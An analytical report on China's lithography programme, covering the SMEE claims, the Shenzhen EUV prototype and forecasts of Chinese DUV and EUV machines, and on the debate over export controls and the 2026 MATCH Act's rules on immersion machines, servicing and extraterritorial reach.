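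In November 2026, SMEE claimed that Chinese suppliers provide more than 90% of the key components in its machines for printing wafers and that these machines were moving into volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). SMEE's record is a reason for caution, since it announced an immersion machine for 28 nm chips in 2023 that no fab had put to use by August 2026. In December 2025, SMEE won a government contract worth about $16 million for a dry machine with a resolution of 110 nm and an overlay of 15 nm. By comparison, the Dutch export rule of 2023 covered immersion machines with an overlay of 1.50 nm or better. It is much easier to use a high share of Chinese parts in a machine like the dry one in that contract, so the 90% figure is weak evidence about immersion lithography.

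### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

China has also built a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. Most of what the public knows about it comes from anonymous sources in Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025). Former ASML engineers completed the prototype in early 2025 by reverse-engineering ASML's machines. ASML's machine is about the size of a school bus, while the Chinese one fills nearly an entire factory floor because the team enlarged it to get more power. The prototype produces EUV light, but Tom's Hardware wrote in August 2026 that it had not yet exposed a wafer.

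The Chinese government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes involved. In 2019 Beijing began offering chip experts abroad signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). Some of the ASML veterans who joined received identity cards in false names. Khan and Flynn had expected export controls to make it illegal for foreign engineers to help China. The recruits in Shenzhen included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML staff, who were harder to deter. They had signed confidentiality agreements, but ASML can do little to enforce them abroad.

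Much of the prototype is foreign-made. The team salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries that hid the buyer. Two of Reuters' sources said the prototype also contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was unaware of this, and Nikon declined to comment. About 100 recent graduates take lithography parts apart and reassemble them while a camera films each desk, and they earn bonuses for succeeding. The prototype shows that China has people who understand how an EUV machine works, but it is much weaker evidence that Chinese industry could supply the parts for a hundred such machines.

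The optics are the main weakness, since the team has struggled to get mirrors as good as those Zeiss makes for ASML. Another weakness is the light source, whose power limits how many wafers a machine can print in an hour because the photoresist needs a certain dose of light. ASML's production machines have sources of roughly 600 watts. Tom's Hardware reports that a group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts.

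In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source that it said was 90% Chinese-made. It delivers 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). All else equal, a machine with this source would take 40 times as long as ASML's to deliver the same dose of light. The company expects to commercialise the source in three to five years. Jo (2026) reported in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* that experts doubted China could develop a viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that China was publicising prototypes partly to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University pointed to a domestic motive, since state-funded projects have to show results.

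Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, briefly confirmed that month that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Rumours have claimed far more than the evidence supports. In March 2025 Chinese media reported that Huawei would begin trial production with EUV that year and mass production in 2026, but nobody with direct knowledge ever confirmed it. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* concluded that the efforts of Chinese toolmakers had "not meaningfully narrowed the gap".

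Reuters' sources said the government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Either date would be fast compared with ASML, which built its first EUV prototype in 2001, with the first commercial chips following in 2019. Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, told Reuters, "No doubt this is technically feasible, it's just a question of timeline."

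### The suspicion that an ASML machine reached China

In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, was reportedly worried that China had obtained a real EUV machine. He had raised the matter with ASML's leaders in a series of meetings, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* (Shah, Dey and Peverieri). ASML replied that it had never sent China an EUV machine or any parts made specially for one. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the government saw no reason to act.

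ASML's denial covers only its own shipments, so it doesn't rule out that other people brought in parts, as Reuters' sources had described six months earlier. Tom's Hardware mentions separate reports of a Chinese prototype that was built around an intercepted light source from Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, and has also produced no chips. A leak of parts seems more likely than the leak of a complete machine, which weighs 180 tons and would be hard to move unnoticed.

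A stolen or smuggled machine would help engineers trying to copy one but would do little for production, because a fab needs many machines, spare parts and people who can repair them.

### When the machines might be ready

A prototype that prints a few chips is still far from a machine that a fab can run profitably. The AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, therefore estimates when China will have two kinds of its own machines in large-scale commercial use: immersion machines that make 7 nm chips and EUV machines that make 5 nm chips. The forecast starts from the year when China reached the start of a stage of development and adds the time that ASML or the whole industry needed for that stage.

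For example, the forecasters treat Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype as the equal of an ASML machine from 2007. ASML launched the 1980Di, which can be used for 7 nm chips, eight years after that, and TSMC began commercial 7 nm production eleven years after. This gives

2025 + 8 = 2033 and 2025 + 11 = 2036

| Milestone | Method | Chinese starting year | Years needed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion, 7 nm | History of the industry | 2002 or 2011 | 30 or 27 | 2032–2038 |
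| Immersion, 7 nm | Matching machines | 2025 | 8 or 11 | 2033–2036 |
| EUV, 5 nm | History of the industry | 2015 or 2021 | 23 | 2038–2044 |
| EUV, 5 nm | Matching machines | 2025 | 12 or 14 | 2037–2039 |

The method is transparent, but it rests mostly on one company's history. The ranges reflect uncertainty about the starting dates, but not the larger uncertainty about whether China will match ASML's pace. The AI Futures Project calls the ranges base rates and lists reasons for adjusting them in both directions.

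China can skip ASML's dead ends, such as the years ASML spent on xenon before turning to tin droplets. It can also steal secrets, hire experienced engineers and take apart the machines it owns. AI could help too, since EUV machines run on millions of lines of code and better simulations could replace some physical experiments. But China's suppliers are far less experienced than Zeiss or the German laser maker Trumpf were when ASML began working on EUV. Chinese firms make less than 1% of the photoresist China uses in DUV machines, and they have barely begun research on resists for EUV.

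Aishengna started production after the forecast appeared, but this changes the forecast dates only a little. If its 2026 machine is as good as the NXT:1950i, which ASML shipped in 2009 according to the forecast's chronology, the same method gives 2032 to 2035, a year earlier than the original forecast.

Other forecasts sound more optimistic about China, partly because they predict different milestones. The bank UBS expects high-volume production of Chinese immersion machines in two to five years but no EUV machine within a decade, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). A factory could produce many machines for 28 nm chips years before any fab uses them to make 7 nm chips in volume. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV machines by 2030. The AI Futures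 Project points out that ASML's EUV machines could have been called pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

Khan and Flynn's 2020 predictions have held up well for lithography. Khan doubted that China could mass-produce chips with only its own tools within five years, and thought any such chips might be decades behind. In 2025 SMEE's best product was still a dry machine for 90 nm chips, a generation from the early 2000s, and hardly any fab wanted it. Khan later estimated that a commercial EUV machine would take at least ten years, which means 2031 at the earliest, before any date in the table. He commented on a draft of the 2026 forecast, so his estimate and that forecast are not wholly independent.

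"Bleak" now looks too strong a word for Chinese toolmakers outside lithography. They supplied more than 40% of the etching and thin-film deposition equipment that Chinese fabs bought in 2025, according to figures from China's semiconductor industry association reported by Tom's Hardware. But in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC, the heads of YMTC and the toolmaker Naura, and others called the industry "small, fragmented, and weak". They were asking Beijing for a national programme, which gave them a reason to stress the industry's weaknesses.

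### How refusal could create competitors

A Chinese fab that can buy from ASML has little reason to buy a Chinese lithography machine, which is slower and ruins more chips. In 2023 a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that academics had tested the domestic machines but "no chip manufacturer has ever dared to activate such a machine". A ban on foreign machines removes the better choice and gives the local maker a guaranteed market.

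Selling machines gives a toolmaker experience as well as money. Engineers find many of a machine's faults only when a fab runs large numbers of real wafers through it, and they need the fab's staff to work out whether the machine or some other step caused a defect. ASML worked so closely with TSMC, its largest customer, to develop EUV that a TSMC director called the two companies "one team". SMEE never had a partner like that. Huawei now uses its influence to get chipmakers to test unproven equipment, according to Techzine's *Huawei leads China's development of an ASML alternative*. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at Bernstein, told the Financial Times that Huawei was playing "a project management role" in the work on DUV machines.

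State money gives China's lithography developers more time to produce results. The third phase of the national chip fund has about $48 billion, and lithography is one of its stated targets. Since the end of 2025, Beijing has also required fabs to buy at least half of the equipment for new capacity from Chinese makers, so even mediocre machines will sell.

In the toolmakers' view, refusing China the machines narrows the technology gap, because Chinese firms gain customers while foreign firms lose revenue that would have paid for research.

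ASML has conflicting incentives when it discusses Chinese competition, because the prospect of a strong Chinese rival supports its case against export controls but worries its investors. In April 2025 its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said China would need "many, many years" to develop EUV technology. If he is right, the argument that refusal creates competitors is weak for EUV in the near future. It is stronger for immersion machines and the simpler tools used alongside them.

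### What China wanted before the controls

The November 2024 CSIS study of how export controls affected toolmakers counters that China had decided to replace foreign tools long before anyone refused to sell them. A 2006 national science plan called for self-sufficiency in semiconductor technology. The 2015 roadmap for Made in China 2025 set targets for tools, including a target for Chinese firms to supply half of the 90 nm lithography machines by 2020. Pottinger adds in *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* that guidelines from 2014 set a goal of making China's chip industry the world's strongest by 2030, in equipment as well as chips.

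The Chinese state backed its plans with money before Washington imposed broad tool controls in 2022. The toolmaker AMEC received an investment from the national chip fund in 2015, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021. CSIS also points to solar panels and electric cars, where China came to dominate or compete strongly even though the United States restricted no exports. In its view, a technology's difficulty predicts China's progress better than whether its export is controlled.

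This reply shows that Beijing wanted its own lithography machines, but ambition had not been enough to produce good ones. China missed its 2020 target by a wide margin, and Chinese fabs kept buying from ASML. Replacing foreign machines takes willing customers as well as plans and subsidies, and the export controls may have created those customers.

The behaviour of the memory-chip maker YMTC is evidence for both sides. In 2019 it began to remove American technology from its supply chain, a project that took up more than 800 people at YMTC and its suppliers. No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, but it feared the same treatment as the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE, which Washington had cut off from American chips in April 2018. CSIS accepts that the controls made Chinese companies and officials want domestic tools more. It denies that this proves China progressed faster,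 because the later controls also made it harder for Chinese toolmakers to get foreign parts and advice.

Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser under President Trump, said that Naura, AMEC and smaller Chinese toolmakers were buying power supplies, vacuum systems and other essential parts from American, European and Japanese firms. Industry sources told CSIS that American toolmakers sometimes even did contract research for Chinese chipmakers. Selling freely to China had therefore also trained its industry. CSIS compares this to selling China nuclear submarines, which it would surely copy. The comparison illustrates how buyers can learn from what they buy, but it is less useful for judging lost revenue, because toolmakers earn a large part of their income in China and no American company depends on selling submarines there.

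### Sales before and after 2022

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese toolmakers' share of the world market | About 2% (Khan and Flynn, 2020) | 3.2% (CSIS, for 2023) |
| Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China | About 10% (industry association, for 2022) | 35% (industry association, for 2025) |
| Naura's revenue | 6.05 billion yuan (2020) | 27.14 billion yuan (first nine months of 2025) |
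| China's share of leading foreign toolmakers' revenue | 25–30% (RAND Forecasting Initiative, year to June 2021) | 39% (House committee, for 2024) |

The rise in the Chinese share from 10% to 35% is the toolmakers' best evidence. Some of the rise may come from how the association counts, since CSIS put the share at 9.6% in 2023 and Bernstein put it at 15%. If all these figures measured the same thing, nearly the whole rise would have happened in two years. TrendForce reports that Goldman Sachs expects fabs in China to spend about $44 billion on equipment in 2026. At that level, a gain of 25 percentage points is worth about $11 billion a year, though Chinese firms would have won part of this business without controls.

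Naura's revenue growth shows no obvious change after the broad controls. If its last quarter of 2025 matched the average of the other three, its revenue grew by about 43% a year from 2020 to 2025. Pottinger gives a rate of 53% a year for the two years to 2021, before those controls. Percentage growth usually slows as a company gets bigger, so the lower rate is not evidence that the controls held Naura back. The figures are consistent with CSIS's finding that Chinese toolmakers were growing very fast before and after the controls.

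CSIS found the same pattern in research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers. Spending grew very quickly throughout, but somewhat more slowly after 2021. CSIS suggests that the controls may have cut off foreign help, or that Chinese fabs may have bought so many foreign machines in advance that they needed fewer domestic ones for a while. The data fit either explanation. They are least informative about lithography because they leave out SMEE and Huawei's toolmaking companies, which don't publish such figures.

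China's share of foreign toolmakers' revenue rose after October 2022, partly because its fabs were stockpiling, and the feared loss of sales came only later. According to CSIS, the three largest American toolmakers' revenue grew faster in China than elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024. China's share of ASML's sales had fallen to about 16% by the first half of 2026, and Applied Materials expected to lose $600 million to $710 million in Chinese revenue in its financial year.

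Higher sales to other customers made up for the decline. In July 2026 ASML raised its forecast of total sales for the year to between €43 billion and €45 billion, more than three and a half times what it sold in 2019. World sales of chipmaking equipment should reach a record $165.9 billion in 2026, according to SEMI (2026), the industry's trade association. Khan and Flynn had predicted that fabs elsewhere would make up for lost Chinese orders. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, made a similar point in 2024, saying that the company plans around world demand for wafers, wherever fabs make them. Still, ASML might have sold even more with free access to China, unless it was already making as many machines as it could.

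American workers may have lost more than American shareholders have. CSIS found that the three American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.1 times US exports of chipmaking equipment to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024, so by then most of what they sold in China came from factories in other countries. Industry sources told CSIS that much of the change began as a legal way around controls that applied only to goods shipped from the United States. More recently, Chinese customers have demanded that toolmakers ship from outside the United States and keep American citizens out of the supply chain.

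### Lithography as a test of the argument

The differences between tools seem at first to contradict the toolmakers' argument that refusal creates competitors. If it did, Chinese firms should have done best in lithography, where the EUV ban is the oldest and firmest restriction, but they did worst there. Their share of lithography sales in China was only 18% in 2025, and most of those machines were for older kinds of chips or for packaging finished ones. These figures fit well with CSIS's explanation that the hardest technologies take longest to develop whatever governments do.

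The substitution argument fits the evidence too. Washington cut off American deposition tools for China's advanced fabs in October 2022, and the makers of Chinese alternatives flourished. YMTC used to get about half of its equipment from American suppliers and is now moving towards fabs equipped mostly with Chinese tools. ASML, meanwhile, went on selling China large numbers of immersion machines, so Chinese fabs had little need for SMEE's or Yuliangsheng's, which on this reading is partly why Chinese lithography lagged.

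Sales figures can't show which explanation is right, because the controls, the subsidies, the stockpiling and Beijing's purchasing rule overlap in time. Beijing might have adopted that rule even without the controls. American Affairs attributes the current pressure on Chinese fabs to use domestic tools more to competition with the United States in AI. CSIS compares growth before and after the controls but does not estimate what Chinese toolmakers would have sold without them. The years before 2022 are also a poor baseline, since Chinese firms had feared a cut-off since 2018.

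Refusal could speed up China's machines, as the toolmakers argue, and still be the better policy. Suppose Chinese fabs would get good domestic immersion machines in 2038 if ASML kept selling, and in 2034 if it stopped in 2026. Refusal would bring the Chinese machines four years sooner but leave the fabs without new ones for eight years. Pottinger accepts this kind of trade-off when he writes that export controls "tend to delay, rather than deny". The drawback is that ASML would face a competitor, and its government would lose its leverage, four years earlier. The value of the delay depends mainly on what China's armed forces and AI companies could do with the extra machines during those eight years.

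CSIS thinks no change in American policy would now persuade China to stop replacing foreign tools. It concludes that partial controls are the worst choice, since they have nearly all the drawbacks of strict controls and few of the benefits. This argument is most convincing for deposition and etching, where Chinese toolmakers already have a substantial share of the domestic market. In lithography, Chinese fabs can still buy ASML's 1980i series, and a complete ban would give Aishengna the committed customers it has so far lacked.

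## The MATCH Act: a 2026 bill on older machines and their servicing

ASML can still sell its 1980i-series immersion machines to Chinese fabs that make older chips, and its engineers still repair machines already in China. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, a bill before the US Congress, would end those sales and require a licence for the repairs. Michael Baumgartner, a Republican from Washington state, introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026 with ten co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would give allied countries a deadline to match American controls on chipmaking tools, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. Congressional leaders added it to the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. As of 9 December, it had not become law.

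### Machines, buyers and an exemption

The first U.S. House text of the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) covers all immersion machines "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This would remove the overlay limits that let ASML keep selling the 1980i series. Exporters would need a licence to send an immersion machine anywhere in China, and officials would have a policy of refusing it. The bill would treat a Chinese-owned fab that makes 28 nm chips for cars like SMIC's 7 nm lines. It also names some etching and deposition tools.

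Besides the tools the bill names, officials would have to list any tool within reach of American law that China and a few other "countries of concern" do not make in high volume and at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Read literally, this could include ASML's dry machines, since hardly any fab has wanted SMEE's. Under a later draft, officials would look for equipment that warrants controls on security grounds, which would give them more room to leave dry machines out.

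Four senators from both parties, led by Pete Ricketts, introduced a companion bill on 13 April, the U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026). It defines the test more exactly. A Chinese tool is comparable if advanced chipmakers elsewhere would be at least as willing to use it as the market leader's. Chinese makers would also have to be able to meet 75% of the demand from the countries of concern. China bought about 90 immersion machines from ASML in 2024, so the volume test would require

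0.75 × 90 ≈ 68 machines a year

Aishengna reportedly plans to make 20 machines in 2027. Even if it passed the test, immersion machines would stay restricted because the bill lists them by name.

A second set of rules depends on the buyer. Fabs that make advanced chips, and those of certain Chinese companies, would lose access to everything American law can reach, including dry lithography machines and spare parts. The April drafts would apply the same restrictions to Chinese toolmakers. The House committee's revised text, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would require officials to examine parts such as deep ultraviolet light sources, optics and lasers.

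The rule on parts partly addresses the objection that refusing to sell China machines creates competitors. Aishengna, one such competitor, depends on Japanese and reportedly German parts, so a ban on parts could slow it down. But if it uses Zeiss lenses, they probably reached China through intermediaries, who are harder to control than manufacturers.

Existing foreign-owned fabs in China are exempt for as long as those foreign companies own and operate them. According to the South Korean newspaper 부산일보's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026), the defence bill spares Samsung's and SK's existing plants. New foreign-owned plants would not qualify. Khan and Flynn had suggested a similar division in 2020. The exemption covers only the new controls, so it does not restore the permission BIS withdrew at the end of 2025, which had let the Korean plants receive American tools without individual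 licences.

### From the April drafts to the defence bill

The bill's first version alarmed toolmakers in the United States and abroad. Freifeld reported for Reuters that one expert called it a "runaway train". The bill covered any fab that SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker had ever owned, as well as the fabs of any company that had a joint venture or research agreement with one of them. Read literally, that could include a Korean company's plant, because the exemption for foreign owners did not apply to this part of the definition.

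Baumgartner soon offered a narrower substitute that kept the countrywide restriction on immersion machines but dropped the countrywide ban on cryogenic etching tools, which Lam Research and Tokyo Electron make. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmakers amend new restrictions on Chinese chipmakers* called the removal of the etching ban somewhat cosmetic, since existing controls already kept the tools from Chinese chipmakers.

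| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | House substitute, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for allies to match | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
| Longest extension | 90 days | 90 days | 60 days |
| Licences to sell listed tools | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Licences for servicing | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | No explicit policy |
| Chipmakers singled out | SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Huawei, Hua Hong and partners | The same | SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, where US controls already apply |
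| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The change on servicing may be smaller than it seems. Freifeld reported that servicing applications would no longer face a policy of denial. But the substitute requires officials to certify every year that applications to export to the restricted fabs face a presumption of denial, and that servicing applications "are reviewed under the same standard". An administration that wanted to stop repairs could read this as extending the presumption of denial to servicing.

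On 22 April the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended form of the substitute by 36 votes to 8, according to the *MATCH Act* page on wtfvote.us, a bill-tracking site. In July supporters found a quicker route through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Sen. Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version would probably include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

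The House still had to accept the chip measures. In August, three conservative groups, American Compass, Heritage Action and the Foundation for American Innovation, urged House leaders to keep the measures in the final bill (Chalfant, 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) was still reporting a possible delay.

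Later that day, House and Senate leaders released separate drafts of the defence bill with identical wording on export controls, according to *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act* (Stan, 2026). Allies would have 150 days, as in the first bills. Servicing would need a licence, existing foreign-owned fabs would be exempt, and the rules would expire after five years. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote that week on the text, which runs to more than 4,000 pages. The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) also contains divisions on water projects and forests, so many members will have reasons unrelated to lithography to vote for or against it.

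Shepardson and Freifeld attribute the chip measures' momentum to revelations about Nvidia head Jensen Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed. American officials accuse the former executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Even if the accusation is true, the affair concerned access to AI chips and is not evidence about what Chinese fabs do with Dutch machines, although it helped a bill that restricts those machines.

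If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the allies' deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 and the rules would lapse at the end of 2031. The AI Futures Project's earliest date for Chinese immersion machines making 7 nm chips in commercial volume is 2032. The rules could therefore lapse while Chinese chipmakers still wanted ASML's machines. BIS could keep similar restrictions under its existing powers, but Congress would no longer require it to.

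### How American law would reach a Dutch machine

The 150 days are short by the standards of earlier Dutch rules. In 2023 almost six months passed between Schreinemacher's letter to parliament and the day the controls took effect, and that was for a policy The Hague had already accepted. A longer deadline would have a cost too, because Chinese fabs could use the time to stockpile. At the 2024 rate they would receive

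90 × 150 / 365 ≈ 37 immersion machines

before the deadline, and about twice as many in the 300 days that the House substitute could have allowed.

During that time, American officials would negotiate. The Senate bill describes an agreement as "the best and most sustainable path" and calls for officials to consider positive incentives, without naming any. It also requires them to judge each country separately and to certify that diplomacy has failed before they act. The House drafts require only a list of the countries that have not complied. Under either version, the United States would then extend its own controls to tools from those countries.

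The bill's legal basis is the American content in foreign machines. The 25% threshold for that content had kept Washington from blocking ASML's EUV sale itself. The MATCH drafts would reduce the threshold to zero, so one controlled American component would be enough to bring a machine under US export controls. BIS had already set a zero threshold for some immersion machines in 2023, but with an exception for countries that require their own licences. The substitute lists removing such exceptions among the methods officials may use.

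Foreign satellite makers avoided American rules by designing out American parts. The April drafts would largely prevent toolmakers from doing the same, because they also cover any foreign machine containing chips designed or made, even indirectly, with American technology, software or equipment. Officials may presume that a chip meets this description. Since nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment, the rule could apply to almost any modern machine with a computer in it.

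Washington could also restrict parts of the Dutch machine rather than the machine itself. ASML's subsidiary Cymer builds light sources in California, and BIS could forbid their use in machines bound for China. This would have a firmer legal basis than a claim over the whole machine, because the light sources are exported from the United States and so already fall under American law. The restriction would also be hard for ASML to avoid, since a lithography machine can't print without a light source.

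ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that the United States could in theory fine companies that disobey, seize their assets or cut them off from American technology. Under the House substitute, the head of BIS would write to the foreign toolmakers' chief executives to set out their obligations and the penalties.

Even an ally that adopted matching controls would remain under American supervision. If American officials decided that the ally had materially weakened its controls, "including through licensing administration policies or practices", they would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days. The Netherlands regained the power to decide on individual sales of the 1970i and 1980i machines when it took over their licensing in 2024. Under the substitute, it could lose that power again if its officials approved too many sales.

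### Repairing the machines already in China

China already owns several hundred DUV machines, so a ban on new ones would leave most of its present capacity intact. The bill's rules on servicing could reduce that capacity.

Since October 2022, American citizens and residents have needed a licence to service equipment in China's advanced fabs, while their Dutch colleagues at ASML have not. In April 2024 the US government asked the Dutch government to stop ASML from servicing some of its machines in China. Reuters reported then that Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, was due to discuss the request with Dutch officials and the company. ASML was still servicing those machines when Congress took up the MATCH Act two years later.

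The April drafts define servicing broadly, to include installation, calibration, repair, software updates, testing and training, whether done in the fab or remotely. The definition also covers "process adjustments" and application support, which help a fab get better results from a machine that already works. Fabs that use multi-patterning depend heavily on calibration, even when nothing is broken.

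The licence requirement would also extend beyond advanced fabs. Under the drafts' definition of countrywide controls, it would cover listed machines anywhere in China except those in the exempt foreign-owned plants. For example, ASML would need a licence to repair an immersion machine that makes chips for washing machines.

Sheehan says many machines need maintenance every couple of days. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the machines need constant servicing. It argues that ending servicing and tightening export rules "could render Huawei’s existing fleet obsolete within a few years". Khan similarly thought in 2021 that unrepaired machines could take years to fail, though he considered the prospect speculative.

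A ban on servicing would probably hurt AI processors before it hurt the older kinds of chips that go into many weapons. A machine whose alignment has drifted by a few nanometres can't print the finest layers of a 7 nm chip, but it may still be good enough for 90 nm ones. The ban would therefore suit a policy aimed at China's computing power, but it would be a poor way to stop a defence fab that needs to make only older chips.

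Chinese fabs have some ways to cope with restrictions on servicing. SMIC developed its N+3 process after American engineers withdrew from advanced fabs, although Japanese and Dutch engineers could still help. China's EUV project has also hired former ASML engineers and is training graduates to work on lithography parts. But the bill would also restrict parts, and skilled workers can't replace a worn-out part without a spare.

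A fab could take parts from some machines to keep others running. Huawei's reported output target for 2026 would need about ten immersion machines, even if they ran at half their theoretical speed. That is about a ninth of the number China bought in 2024, so the target would remain possible even if most of those machines stopped working. Reusing parts works less well for components that wear out at the same rate in every machine, and a fab would still have to keep the remaining machines precisely calibrated. A servicing ban would therefore probably take years to cut Huawei's output, but it could make it much harder for China to expand production.

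Refusing repairs would also make it harder for Washington to detect diverted machines. In 2023, BIS relied on toolmakers' staff when it answered the concern that foundries might secretly pass their machines to military producers. If those engineers leave, nobody from outside will be in the fab to notice that a machine has moved. A licensing system could let them stay for routine repairs but forbid them to improve the fab's process. However, approving more repairs would make the machines less likely to become obsolete.

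### The case for the bill in Washington

Sponsors present the bill as a security measure. A summary in Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* calls chipmaking equipment "dual-use tools that support China’s military modernization". The first House text lists fifteen companies, most of them toolmakers, as especially crucial to military-civil fusion. It gives no evidence about any of them, and the substitute drops the list. Congressman Bill Huizenga also linked the bill to AI, saying in *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, that China was using American and allied equipment to pursue global AI dominance.

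The argument about AI is more convincing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, said in a statement quoted by Manufacturing Dive that the bill would better preserve American AI leadership "over the long term". That timescale fits the evidence on Huawei, whose output will probably depend more on lithography once Chinese memory production grows. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, went too far when he claimed in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these tools "China can’t make their own chips", since China has several hundred DUV machines in its fabs and can plainly keep making chips for some time.

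Supporters also point to the gap between American and allied rules. FDD Action says that incomplete Dutch and Japanese controls let Chinese chipmakers import hundreds of older DUV machines and use multi-patterning to make advanced chips with them. SMIC did use multi-patterning to make its 7 nm chips. A countrywide ban is more contentious, because many of the same machines are used to make ordinary chips and the ban would block those too. Fedasiuk and Torres, who want controls based on what a machine can do, would accept that loss because a fab can change what it uses a machine for after delivery.

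Some of the pressure for the bill comes from distrust of the American executive. Freifeld reported that the Trump administration had held back new controls on chipmaking tools and loosened those on advanced chips. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* interprets the bill as an attempt to put the controls into law. Supporters might want that because BIS had suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies during trade talks with China. But the bill would still leave the Commerce Department to decide on servicing licences and help draw up the lists of machines and fabs, which would give an administration many ways to be lenient.

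American toolmakers have long complained that foreign rivals can sell to customers they themselves have to refuse. The House committee's figures on sales to listed Chinese buyers support this complaint. The toolmakers want the same limits for everyone, not necessarily more limits, and the first draft alarmed the industry partly because it added restrictions.

The substitute gives American companies considerable protection. It states that nothing in it directs officials to impose controls that allies do not match. It also forbids officials to extend the allies' deadline in a way that would harm the technology leadership of American companies relative to allied ones. Equal rules can serve security, because without them a foreign supplier takes the order. But the second clause has little to do with Chinese weapons, since a Dutch deposition tool is as useful to a Chinese arms maker as an American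 one. Protecting American companies against allied competitors is a commercial aim, and it gives the allies good reason to doubt that the bill is only about security.

### Objections from ASML and the allies

ASML declined to comment on the revised bill in April. Boero (2026) reported in *Le géant européen ASML s'oppose au MATCH Act* that by December the company publicly opposed the bill and feared knock-on effects across the chip industry. According to Stan, ASML also told members of the Dutch parliament that the restrictions could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation.

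IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. At the exchange rate Manufacturing Dive used for ASML's 2025 results, that is about €7.7 billion, or 17–18% of ASML's forecast sales for 2026. All sales to China made up about 16% of the company's total in the first half of the year. The estimate therefore seems to assume that ASML would lose nearly all its Chinese business, including dry machines and sales to foreign-owned fabs. The actual loss would probably be smaller unless officials listed dry machines too or Beijing retaliated against the company. Other customers have so far made up for falling Chinese sales, but they might not replace a loss on this scale.

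ASML argues that the bill would backfire, mainly because denying China machines speeds up Chinese toolmaking. The bill's supporters can answer that keeping good machines out of China for a few more years is worth that result. ASML's argument about servicing is stronger. A fab that can't get its foreign machines repaired has reason to avoid buying more of them, even for uses that no government wants to restrict, and a Chinese toolmaker can promise to keep its engineers on site.

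The Dutch government objects above all to the bill's reach beyond US borders, which it has called unacceptable between partners. Sjoerdsma told parliament in November that the bill goes "way too far". On 9 December he travelled to Washington for two days of talks with officials and lawmakers, which the Associated Press called a "last-ditch effort" to stop the bill. Stan also reported that the prime minister, Rob Jetten, wanted Europe to decide "our own economic future".

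Washington can reply that it has a legitimate interest in where American technology goes, and that it waited years before threatening to act alone. This argument is reasonable for a light source built in California, but much less so for a Dutch machine that comes under American law because of a single chip. If every country made the same claim, China could forbid sales of any foreign product that contained a Chinese component, and few companies could sell anything without several governments' consent.

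The Netherlands weakened its case somewhat by repeatedly adopting limits almost identical to the American ones. Its ministers presented these as Dutch security decisions, so American lawmakers might reasonably expect pressure to produce another such decision. But the earlier rules let the Dutch government approve sales case by case. The MATCH Act would remove most of that freedom, even for fabs making chips that the government has never considered a threat.

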